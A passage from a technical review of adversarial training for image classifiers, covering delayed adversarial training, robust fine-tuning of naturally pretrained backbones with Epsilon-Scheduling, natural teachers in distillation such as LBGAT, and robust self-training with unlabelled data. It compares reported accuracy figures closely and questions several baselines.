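The delayed schedule avoids this problem because its natural epochs replace adversarial ones. Gupta and colleagues found that the schedule raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.4 points for a ResNet-50 and 2.0 for a ResNet-18, without changing PGD accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose for the WideResNet and fell for both smaller networks.

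In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) offer a reason why natural weights might help on clean images. Suppose a network can recognise cars by their wheels or their headlights. Of the car pictures, 60% show both, 20% only wheels and 20% only headlights. A naturally trained network that relies only on wheels fails on the headlights-only pictures, so training pushes it to learn headlights too. In adversarial training, the new feature is at first impure, as feature purification theory uses the term, and an attacker can exploit it on every picture that shows headlights. Learning it can therefore raise the average adversarial loss, so training may stop at wheels. A network that starts adversarial training from natural weights already has both features.

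The numerical example shows only that this can happen. It uses constants that let the impurity affect the output up to three times as strongly as the feature itself, whereas the original theory describes many tiny impurities.

They also tested natural starting weights in a method that uses a natural network as a teacher. Clean accuracy was 83.45% with those weights and 82.50% without them, while PGD accuracy was 56.80% with them and 55.72% without. The method already trains the natural teacher, so using its weights requires no extra training. The result may not carry over to adversarial training without a teacher, and a difference of about one point could partly reflect chance.

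### Robustness

The evidence that starting with natural training raises robustness is much weaker. The next table gives the change in percentage points for each CIFAR-10 comparison. The natural epochs replace adversarial epochs in some comparisons and are added to them in others.

| Comparison | Natural epochs | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | Replace | +1.1 | +1.2 | PGD |
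| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Replace | −0.8 | +0.1 | PGD |
| Li and colleagues, switch at epoch 100 | Replace | −0.7 | −1.5 | AutoAttack |
| Jiang and Singh, with gradient projection | Added | +0.4 | 0.0 | AutoAttack |
| Zhou and Pei, with a natural teacher | Added | +1.0 | +1.1 | PGD |
| Gowda and colleagues, plain adversarial training | Added | +1.6 | −7.4 | PGD |
| Gowda and colleagues, TRADES | Added | −1.5 | −1.9 | PGD |

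The gains in robustness all come from PGD tests. Neither comparison under AutoAttack found any.

The loss of 7.4 points is hard to explain by the starting weights alone. Gowda and colleagues took their baseline figures from published work, so the networks with and without natural weights may have had different training recipes. Higher clean accuracy with much lower robustness is also typical of robust overfitting. In their comparison of checkpoints, plain adversarial training lost 5.75 points under AutoAttack between its best epoch and its last, while clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points. If the published baseline was an early checkpoint and the new network a late one, much of the difference could come from the choice of checkpoint. That wouldn't as easily explain the result for TRADES, which lost accuracy on both measures.

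Delaying adversarial training helped most on MNIST, at attack budgets larger than the one used in training. Gupta and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3, and at that budget the delayed and ordinary networks scored 91.9% and 91.4% under PGD. At 0.36, the delayed network scored 62.2% and the ordinary one 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet showed no such advantage. At 12/255, it scored 35.5% with delayed training and 35.7% without.

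## Adversarial fine-tuning of naturally pretrained models

Most publicly available image networks were trained naturally on a million or more photographs. Developers often reuse such a network, called a backbone, for a new task with far fewer images. They replace its last layer with a new one, called the head, that has one output per new class, and then continue training. In robust fine-tuning, this continued training is adversarial. The starting weights come from natural training, as in delayed adversarial training, but here the natural training used a different and usually much larger set of images.

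Features learned from so much clean data might help a network become robust on the new task, or they might be too fragile to help, in which case the backbone would need adversarial pretraining.

### The case for robust backbones

Early evidence favoured robust backbones. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and then on CIFAR-10. Using PGD examples in both stages gave 5.2 points more accuracy under PGD attack than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone.

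In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) went further and called robust pretraining indispensable. They adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-50 starting from random weights, natural ImageNet weights and robust ImageNet weights on Caltech256 (257 object categories), CUB200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
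|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Natural | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

Robustly pretrained weights were clearly the best starting point, but naturally pretrained weights were far better than random ones. Natural pretraining provided 70% of robust pretraining's gain in robust accuracy on CUB200, 60% on Stanford Dogs and 49% on Caltech256. Calling robust pretraining "indispensable" therefore overstates these results.

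TWINS is a method for preserving a backbone's robustness during fine-tuning. It trains two copies of the network that share all their weights except in the batch normalisation layers. One copy uses the normalisation statistics from robust pretraining, and the other computes new ones from each batch. Across five datasets, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.2 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.2 points, compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust weights.

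Natural backbones do worst when their weights stay frozen. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared natural and robust versions of two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. When they froze the backbone and adversarially trained only the head, the natural backbones never exceeded 2% robust accuracy, while the robust ones reached between 36% and 54%. Xing and colleagues' frozen ResNet-18 failed similarly. When Hua, Gu and colleagues retrained all the weights, the gap narrowed to 1.2 points for ViT on CIFAR-10 but was still 14.4 points for Swin on Caltech256.

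More pretraining data did not close the gap. Hua and colleagues tested a ViT pretrained on about two billion images with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. After full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256, its robust accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 25.9% for the ViT pretrained naturally on ImageNet and 36.7% for the one pretrained robustly.

RoLI first trains the head adversarially on a frozen robust backbone and then fine-tunes all the weights. It raised average AutoAttack accuracy over five datasets from 48.3% to 57.0%. About 70% of that gain came from Stanford Dogs, which takes its images from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned the breeds. On that dataset, RoLI scored exactly the same as training the head alone. RoLI also helps little with a natural backbone, because the head has no robust features to use.

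*AutoLoRa* (2023) attributes the difficulty to conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients, which it reports diverge in the backbone. It therefore trains the backbone only on the adversarial objective and uses the natural objective to train a low-rank branch, a small set of extra weights alongside the backbone. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that this method also gave its worst results with natural pretraining.

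### Delayed adaptation

Ngnawé and colleagues then studied natural backbones on their own. The six they used were ViT, Swin, ResNet-50, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and CLIP versions of ViT and ConvNeXt. The tasks were Caltech256, CUB200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). They fine-tuned all the weights for 50 epochs, using AutoAttack's version of PGD with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

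With the budget fixed at 4/255 throughout, some backbones hardly learned the task. On Aircraft, none of the six exceeded 8.4% accuracy even on clean images. Ngnawé and colleagues call clean accuracy well below that of natural fine-tuning "suboptimal transfer". They found it at every budget they tried in a closer study of ViT and Swin. Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and training at 4/255 lowered it by at least 10% on every dataset.

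The networks also started learning late. In natural fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues define the delay as the number of epochs before clean validation accuracy passes 5%. The correlation between this delay and the severity of suboptimal transfer was above 90%.

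That correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss of accuracy. Part of it follows from how the delay is defined, since a network that never passes 5% has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. A larger budget could also lengthen the delay and lower the accuracy independently. Still, a network that starts late has little time left to learn, and its learning rate is lower by then, because the rate followed a cosine curve and had fallen to about a third of its peak by epoch 30.

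### Raising the budget gradually

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, begins with natural fine-tuning and then raises the budget in a straight line to its target $\epsilon_g$. In epoch $t$, the budget is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\epsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set $T_1$ to 12 and $T_2$ to 37. With a target of 4/255, the budget is zero for the first 12 epochs, 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and 4/255 from epoch 37 onwards. Skipping the attack in the natural epochs would reduce computation by about a fifth, using Bartoldson and colleagues' way of counting.

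The table shows some of the results at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Backbone and task | Fixed budget | Epsilon-Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt, Cars | 69.6% / 43.2% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| ViT, Dogs | 56.4% / 20.0% | 70.7% / 15.7% |

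Averaged over all 30 combinations of backbone and task, clean accuracy rose from 38% to 76% and robust accuracy from 21% to 36%. Clean accuracy improved in every combination, but robust accuracy fell in nine. At 8/255, where the fixed budget failed more often, the schedule again improved clean accuracy in every combination, and robust accuracy fell in only three.

Four of the nine losses at 4/255 were on Stanford Dogs, where all four backbones pretrained on ImageNet lost 2.6 to 5.3 points of robustness and both CLIP backbones gained. The ImageNet backbones had already learned to recognize the dog breeds during pretraining, so they probably benefited less from starting at a smaller budget. For them, the schedule's main effect may have been to cut the epochs at the full budget from 50 to 13.

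Both parts of the schedule matter, as a test with Swin on Cars shows. The cells again give clean, then robust accuracy.

| Natural epochs | Full budget from epoch | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2% / 31.9% | 6.5% / 3.2% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% / 44.7% | 63.3% / 21.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% / 29.5% | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% / 48.6% | 74.8% / 26.0% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
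| 12 | 30 | 83.0% / 47.3% | 78.1% / 26.6% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% / 43.2% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% / 35.8% | 81.1% / 16.6% |

With a perturbation budget of 4/255, raising the budget gradually provides most of the benefit, even with no natural epochs. At 8/255, starting with 12 natural epochs adds another 15 points of clean accuracy and 5 of robust accuracy when the budget reaches its target at epoch 30. Switching abruptly from zero to the full budget after those 12 epochs ruins the network. At 4/255, reaching the full budget at epoch 25 or 30 gives four to five more points of robust accuracy than the standard setting, with slightly lower clean accuracy.

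Some of the fixed-budget baselines were probably weak. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by clean accuracy, in a 30-minute search that stopped poor runs early. Such a search could easily reject a setting that starts slowly but ends well. They used the same settings for the schedule, so the comparison is even-handed, but both methods might have done better with other settings.

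Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 results support this suspicion. On CUB200 at 8/255, their natural backbone reached 53.3% clean and 19.7% robust accuracy with a fixed budget. Ngnawé and colleagues report 30.9% and 8.3% with a fixed budget, and 59.5% and 8.7% with the schedule. The teams used different pretrained weights, optimisers and versions of PGD, so the gap may have several causes, but it suggests that careful tuning can sometimes improve robustness more than a schedule does.

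### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also introduce a measure called expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon\,d\epsilon$$

They estimate it by measuring accuracy at every whole multiple of 1/255 up to the target. With a target of 4/255, clean accuracy and accuracy at the full budget each count for an eighth of the total, and accuracy at each of the three budgets in between counts for a quarter. The schedule improved this measure in all 30 combinations at both targets.

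Expected robustness is an average over attack budgets, so a network can score well on it and still be seriously weak at the full budget. Suppose one network's accuracy is 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% as the budget rises from 0 to 4/255, and another's is 58%, 54%, 50%, 46% and 42%. Both have an expected robustness of 50%, but the second is about four times as accurate at 4/255. In the ViT example on Stanford Dogs, the schedule raised expected robustness from 36.9% to 41.6%, but robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by more than four points.

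Expected robustness suits settings where perturbations vary in size and are often small. An attacker who can use the full perturbation budget has no reason to pick a smaller perturbation at random, so robust accuracy at the target perturbation size is a better measure of security. Expected robustness is most useful for choosing between networks with similar robust accuracy at that size.

### Missing or destroyed features

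Fixed-budget fine-tuning could fail because natural backbones lack the features that a robust classifier needs, or because the first adversarial updates destroy useful features. The schedule's success is strong evidence against the first explanation, at least in its simplest form. Starting from the same natural weights, CLIP ConvNeXt reached 1.6% robust accuracy on Cars with a fixed budget and 74.1% with the schedule.

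The order of the budgets matters more than their average size. Ngnawé and colleagues also trained networks with a random budget in each epoch, drawn uniformly between zero and the target, so the average was half the target, as in the standard schedule. But CLIP ConvNeXt reached only 8.1% clean and 3.9% robust accuracy on Cars, probably because large perturbations were common early in training.

The abrupt switch is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can undo what a network has learned. After 12 epochs of natural fine-tuning, Swin should have been classifying clean car images well. When adversarial training began at the full budget, its validation accuracy fell to its initial level and never recovered.

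The adversarial loss may explain this collapse. A network that ignores the image and gives all 196 car models the same probability has a loss of $\ln 196\approx5.3$, with or without an attack. If an attack makes a network give the correct model a probability of 0.0001, its loss is 9.2. For a natural network under a strong attack, the quickest way to reduce the loss may therefore be to stop responding to the image. Consistent with this, Ngnawé and colleagues also observed that when they trained Swin on Cars with a fixed budget, the clean and adversarial losses stayed nearly equal for about 20 epochs, as they would if the output hardly depended on the image. With a small budget, some natural features still predict the label under attack, so using them still lowers the loss.

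Accuracy can collapse even when the pretrained features are still there. Hua and colleagues froze the backbone weights of a natural ViT and adversarially trained a low-rank branch and a new head. Clean accuracy on Caltech256 was 1.0%, compared with 53.8% when they trained only the head. The pretrained weights were intact in both cases, so the branch must have made their features unusable.

The near-chance results look more like the effect of early damage to the pretrained features than of a lack of useful ones. But frozen natural backbones had almost no robustness, so the pretrained features were not already robust. Adversarial training had to build robust features from them, and it could do so only if they survived the first epochs.

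Ngnawé and colleagues measured accuracy and loss but not the features. A simple test would be to freeze the backbone after a few epochs at the full budget and train a new head on clean images. If this head did much worse than one trained on the original backbone, the early epochs must have destroyed useful features. If it did about as well, the features would still be there, and the problem would be that the network had stopped using them.

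Other experiments could find the source of the damage. Starting with a head already trained on clean images would show whether the random head causes it. Training for much longer at a fixed budget, with a high learning rate, would show whether the delay only uses up time. Running the schedule from random weights would show how much its success depends on natural pretraining.

### Natural and robust backbones compared

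Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust backbones, which allows a direct comparison for ConvNeXt. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255. They used the schedule for the natural backbones and a fixed budget for the robust one.

| ConvNeXt backbone | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, ImageNet | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Natural, CLIP | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
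| Robust, ImageNet | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |

The robustly pretrained backbone had the highest robust accuracy on Aircraft and Caltech256, by 11.3 and 5.6 points. On Cars, the CLIP backbone beat it by 5.7 points in robust accuracy and 4.8 in clean accuracy. So natural pretraining can outperform robust pretraining, though CLIP was pretrained on far more data. These results use only AutoAttack's version of PGD. The team ran the full AutoAttack only on Swin, where it lowered the scheduled networks' robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

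The schedule is much less useful for a backbone that is already robust. It raised the robust ConvNeXt's clean accuracy on Aircraft by 1.9 points but cut its robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, in which natural training contaminates even pure features.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark from an overlapping team, compares 40 backbones on six small datasets. The researchers fine-tuned each backbone separately with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They ranked the 80 combinations by accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack with three norms, and on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

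The best type of backbone depended on how much fine-tuning it received. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a natural ConvNeXt trained with TRADES ranked first, and the best robust backbone ranked ninth. With only five epochs, or with only the head trained, robust backbones took the top three places. The best total score after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning was 61% higher than after five epochs and 53% higher than with only the head trained.

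This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of robust pretraining. Only five of the 40 backbones were robust, and all five were trained for robustness on the standard ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, while the winning natural backbone used a version with about 14 million. The ranking also counts accuracy on clean and blurred images, so the top-ranked backbone isn't necessarily the most accurate under attack.

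The winning natural backbone also needed no budget schedule. TRADES may have helped, because its loss includes the ordinary loss on clean images, which penalizes a network that ignores the image even when the attack is strong. Ngnawé and colleagues used only plain adversarial training, which has no such term. Combining their schedule with TRADES would show whether both solve the same problem.

### Fast attacks

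Robust backbones also seem to make fast one-step attacks safe to train with. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a robust Swin on several datasets with either the fast gradient sign method or seven-step PGD. At 4/255 and 8/255, they found none of the catastrophic overfitting that often affects one-step training from scratch. The one-step method took a quarter of the time PGD did. Its robust accuracy was on average 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

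Training fewer weights made the method even more stable. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning broke down at 16/255, but training only the head remained stable at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that limiting how much the features can change keeps the network away from solutions that cause catastrophic overfitting.

These results may not carry over to natural backbones. One-step attacks work well when the loss is nearly linear around each image. Robust pretraining probably makes it so before fine-tuning starts, but natural pretraining does not. Epsilon-Scheduling might help by keeping perturbations small early in fine-tuning, but Ngnawé and colleagues used a seven-step attack throughout, so they did not test it with one-step attacks.

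### Language models

Language models can be used to test whether a stronger naturally pretrained backbone gains more from the same adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied several families of pretrained models on classification tasks such as spam detection. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust, so scale and natural pretraining alone were not enough to ensure robustness.

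Larger models gained more robustness from each adversarial example, but less from each unit of computation. For example, if a model ten times as large needs a third as many examples, it still uses more than three times as much computation. A larger naturally pretrained model is therefore a better starting point when adversarial examples are scarce, but not when computation is the main limit.

For every model in the study, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders gained from additional adversarial training. The trend across sizes suggests that this could eventually reverse for larger models. Because every model started from natural pretraining, the comparison doesn't show how the same models would have done with robust pretraining. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement with size came from better features and how much from having more weights to adapt.

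*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a theoretical case where natural pretraining can't be enough. It studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining makes such a model an optimal robust classifier for each new task as the amount of data grows, but natural pretraining does not, even with unlimited data. The result resembles the failure of frozen natural image backbones, and it leaves open what adversarial fine-tuning could achieve by changing the weights.

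## A naturally trained model as teacher

A natural network can teach a robust student through knowledge distillation, in which the student learns to match the network's predictions, alongside or in place of the labels.

An ordinary label for a cat picture gives the class "cat" a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A teacher's prediction might give 90% to cat, 8% to dog and almost nothing to truck, so it also shows which classes look alike. Such targets are called soft labels. Natural networks tend to be very confident on their training images, so their soft labels often differ little from ordinary ones. Dividing the network's raw outputs, or logits, by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities can soften the labels further. For logits of 8, 4 and 0, the probabilities are about 98%, 2% and 0%. At a temperature of 4, they become 67%, 24% and 9%.

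*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) notes that copying a natural teacher on clean images doesn't make the student robust. The student still has to train on attacked images, and the teacher can only change the targets for those images.

### Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (LBGAT), train a natural and a robust network side by side. If $g_\phi$ gives the natural network's logits and $f_\theta$ the robust network's, the loss is

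$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g_\phi(x)\big)+L(\phi,x,y)\Big]$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the robust network's logits on the attacked image and the natural network's logits on the clean one. The second is the ordinary loss for the natural network. The robust network has no label term, so the labels affect it only through the natural network. When Cui and colleagues added a label term for it on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 57.55% to 55.50%.

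The squared difference trains both networks. If the natural network's logit for "cat" is 10 and the robust network's is 4, the loss pulls the 10 down as well as the 4 up. The teacher never trains on attacked images, but it moves towards answers that the robust network can match. This seems to improve robustness. On CIFAR-100, the robust network reached 67.72% clean accuracy and 30.20% under PGD with a fixed natural teacher, and 66.29% and 34.30% with a co-trained one, even though the fixed teacher was an ensemble of two large networks and the co-trained one was only a ResNet-18.

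Keeping the two networks' weights separate also helped. When the networks shared their convolution weights, the best model's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 29.34% to 27.26%.

The next table shows the main results for a WideResNet-34-10 student with a co-trained ResNet-18 teacher. Some versions include the TRADES penalty, with weight $\beta$. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

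| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.92% / 52.64% | 56.50% / 26.87% |
| LBGAT, no penalty | 88.22% / 52.86% | 70.03% / 27.05% |
| LBGAT, $\beta=6$ | 81.98% / 53.14% | 60.43% / 29.34% |

Cui and colleagues report a robustness gain of 2.44 points on CIFAR-100, although the figures in their table differ by 2.47. The baseline is their own run of TRADES, with a penalty weight from the original TRADES paper. This baseline doesn't look unusually weak, since the best earlier result they list for this architecture is 26.94%.

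The gain depends on combining the teacher with the TRADES penalty. Without the penalty, LBGAT raised clean accuracy by 13.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.2. Adding LBGAT to TRADES also changes both the source of the targets and the images they are used on. TRADES applies its label loss to clean images, and LBGAT replaces that term with one on attacked images. Some of the 2.47 points could come from the change of images. A version that used ordinary labels on the attacked images and kept the penalty would show how much.

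*AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) later compared LBGAT with TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10, apparently without the TRADES penalty in LBGAT. LBGAT's AutoAttack accuracy was 1.2 points higher on CIFAR-100 but 1.2 points lower on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method adds a loss that pulls the natural network's outputs further towards the robust network's. This raised LBGAT's AutoAttack accuracy from 52.23% to 53.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.16% to 27.79% on CIFAR-100. The paper also reports that the robust network did better when its teacher was somewhat less accurate on clean images. The results tables omit the robust network's clean accuracy, so it may have fallen as robustness rose.

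The student's size may also matter. Zhou and Pei tried natural teachers in five distillation methods on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, all five beat plain adversarial training with a WideResNet-34-10 student, and all five did worse with a ResNet-18. LBGAT gained 2.8 points with the larger network and lost 5.9 with the smaller one. Zhou and Pei suggest that a small network can't match a natural network's predictions, and that softening the predictions makes the task easier. In their own method, which also starts from natural weights, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.64% to 83.45% and its PGD accuracy from 53.40% to 56.81%. Under AutoAttack it scored 51.87%, compared with 48.72% for TRADES.

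### Labelling extra images

In robust self-training, a naturally trained teacher labels extra images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use TRADES to train the student on both these images and the original labelled ones. The teacher gives only its top predicted class for each image, so the student doesn't learn from it which classes look alike.

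For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. Another naturally trained classifier selected images that seemed to belong to the ten classes, so natural training helped choose the images as well as label them. The table gives accuracy under PGD-type attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Labels for the extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
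|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | – | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust consistency training | None | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | Natural teacher | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Natural self-training | Natural teacher | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust consistency training penalises the network when an attack on one of the extra images changes its answer, but doesn't give it the right answer. It gained about one point of robustness, and robust self-training gained six more. The two methods differ in other details too, but the comparison suggests the images are of little use without labels. The last row confirms that the teacher's labels provide no robustness unless the student also trains on attacked images.

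The labels don't have to come from a natural network, however. SVHN has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier ones, all with true labels. Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels on the easier images with ones from a natural teacher. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the teacher's labels and 86.4% with the true ones, so the teacher's labels gave 96% of the gain from true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

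In robust self-training, then, a natural teacher is mainly a cheap substitute for human labelling, and it needs few labels itself. With only 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones, the method produced a more robust model than supervised training on all 50,000 labels.

A simple model explains why imperfect labels are good enough. Suppose the two classes are noisy clusters with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a linear classifier learns by averaging each input times its label. If $\tilde y_i$ is the teacher's label for input $i$, $y_i$ is the true label and there are $m$ inputs, the learned weights are

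$$\hat\theta=\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i\,y_i\Big)\mu+\text{noise}$$

If the teacher is right two thirds of the time, the number in brackets is about 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. The signal is a third as long as it would be with perfect labels, but it points the same way, and only the direction affects the classifier's decisions. More images reduce the noise. Carmon and colleagues prove that in this model, a robust classifier needs many more inputs than an accurate one, but not many more labels.

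### How the trade-off can disappear

Robust self-training raised clean accuracy as well as robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses linear regression to explain how this can happen. The correct answer is $x\cdot\theta^*$ with no noise, and the attacker's changes never alter it, so the true weights $\theta^*$ are perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Any trade-off must come from too little data. Many sets of weights fit the training examples, and training picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

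Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1. The attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which leaves the true answer unchanged.

- Natural training gives (0, 0, 1), the shortest weights that fit the example.
- Resisting the attack requires the first two weights to add up to the third, so adversarial training gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).

Suppose new inputs have uncorrelated features with mean squares of 1, 9 and 1. The natural model is wrong by 1 on the first weight, so its mean squared error is 1. The adversarial model is wrong by 0.5 on each of the first two weights, so its error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9, or 2.5. The adversarial model has learned something true about the attack, but its clean error is higher because it puts too much weight on the second feature, which varies most.

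Robust self-training considers the same robust solutions but picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the natural model's. In this example, that solution is (0.9, 0.1, 1), which has an error of only 0.1. The attack doesn't change the solution's predictions, so its robust error is also 0.1.

The paper proves that, in this setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the natural model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof is geometric. The solutions that fit the data and resist the attack form a flat surface that contains the true weights. If distance is the average squared difference in predictions, moving from the natural model to the nearest point on that surface can't increase the distance to the true weights. Measuring that distance requires the unlabelled inputs.

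The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a noiseless linear problem. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off shrank but didn't disappear. Without extra unlabelled images, natural training had 95.2% clean accuracy and plain adversarial training had 87.3%, a gap of 7.9 points. With them, natural self-training had 96.4% and robust self-training had 91.8%, a gap of 4.6 points. Robust self-training also raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%.

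### Natural teachers, robust teachers and label smoothing

Soft labels might help by discouraging overconfidence, whatever their source. Label smoothing does this without a teacher. With ten classes, it might give the correct class 91% and each of the others 1%. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) argues that distillation is useful only if it outperforms this simpler method. Whether the teacher matters is a more pressing question in adversarial training, because softer labels also reduce robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that researchers still lack a unified explanation of why soft labels help. *Soften to Defend* (2024) refines the labels during training without a separate teacher.

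Robust self-training with top-choice labels largely avoids this objection, but LBGAT does not. Cui and colleagues didn't compare their natural teacher with label smoothing or with a robust teacher.

Two other teams ran controls of this kind with ResNet-18 students. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) changed only the soft labels in one distillation method. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) compared adversarial training on ordinary labels with training on a mixture of those labels and a teacher's predictions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

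| Experiment | No teacher | Natural teacher | Robust teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 85.67% / 47.88% (smoothing) | 85.02% / 42.87% | 83.38% / 51.49% |
| Maroto and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 84.22% / 46.99% | 86.28% / 44.63% | 82.70% / 47.66% |
| Maroto and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 56.91% / 19.67% | 62.09% / 19.56% | 56.87% / 24.61% |

The robust teacher's advantage can't come from the softness of its labels alone, because its student was 3.6 points more robust than the one trained with label smoothing. The natural teacher's student did worse than the label-smoothing student on both clean and attacked images. But Zi and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and the natural teacher's labels were more sharply concentrated on the correct class than the robust teacher's. Zhou and Pei's results suggest that a higher temperature would have helped.

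In the experiments by Maroto and colleagues, natural teachers mainly improved clean accuracy. Robustness fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on CIFAR-100. The teacher made its predictions on the attacked images, so a natural teacher could pass on the mistakes it made under attack. The researchers tuned the runs with natural teachers for clean accuracy and those with robust teachers for robust accuracy, which exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of teacher. Another of their CIFAR-100 runs with a natural teacher reached 61.90% clean and 21.23% robust accuracy, both higher than with ordinary labels.

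The case for natural teachers is therefore strongest on CIFAR-100. Maroto and colleagues suggest that soft labels help more there because many of its hundred classes are similar. None of these studies tested this explanation against label smoothing on CIFAR-100. Researchers could do so by keeping the teacher's confidence in the correct class but shuffling the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If the student did equally well, the information about similar classes would be unnecessary.

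Recent work on certified training also supports using robust teachers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a student to match a teacher's internal features, taken from just before the last layer, instead of its predictions. The teacher's features are computed only on the clean image, and the student has to match them across all the allowed perturbations. An adversarially trained teacher significantly improved the balance between certified robustness and clean accuracy, and experiments with different teachers showed that the teacher's robustness was essential. Adversarial training must therefore make a network's features more useful to the student even on clean images.

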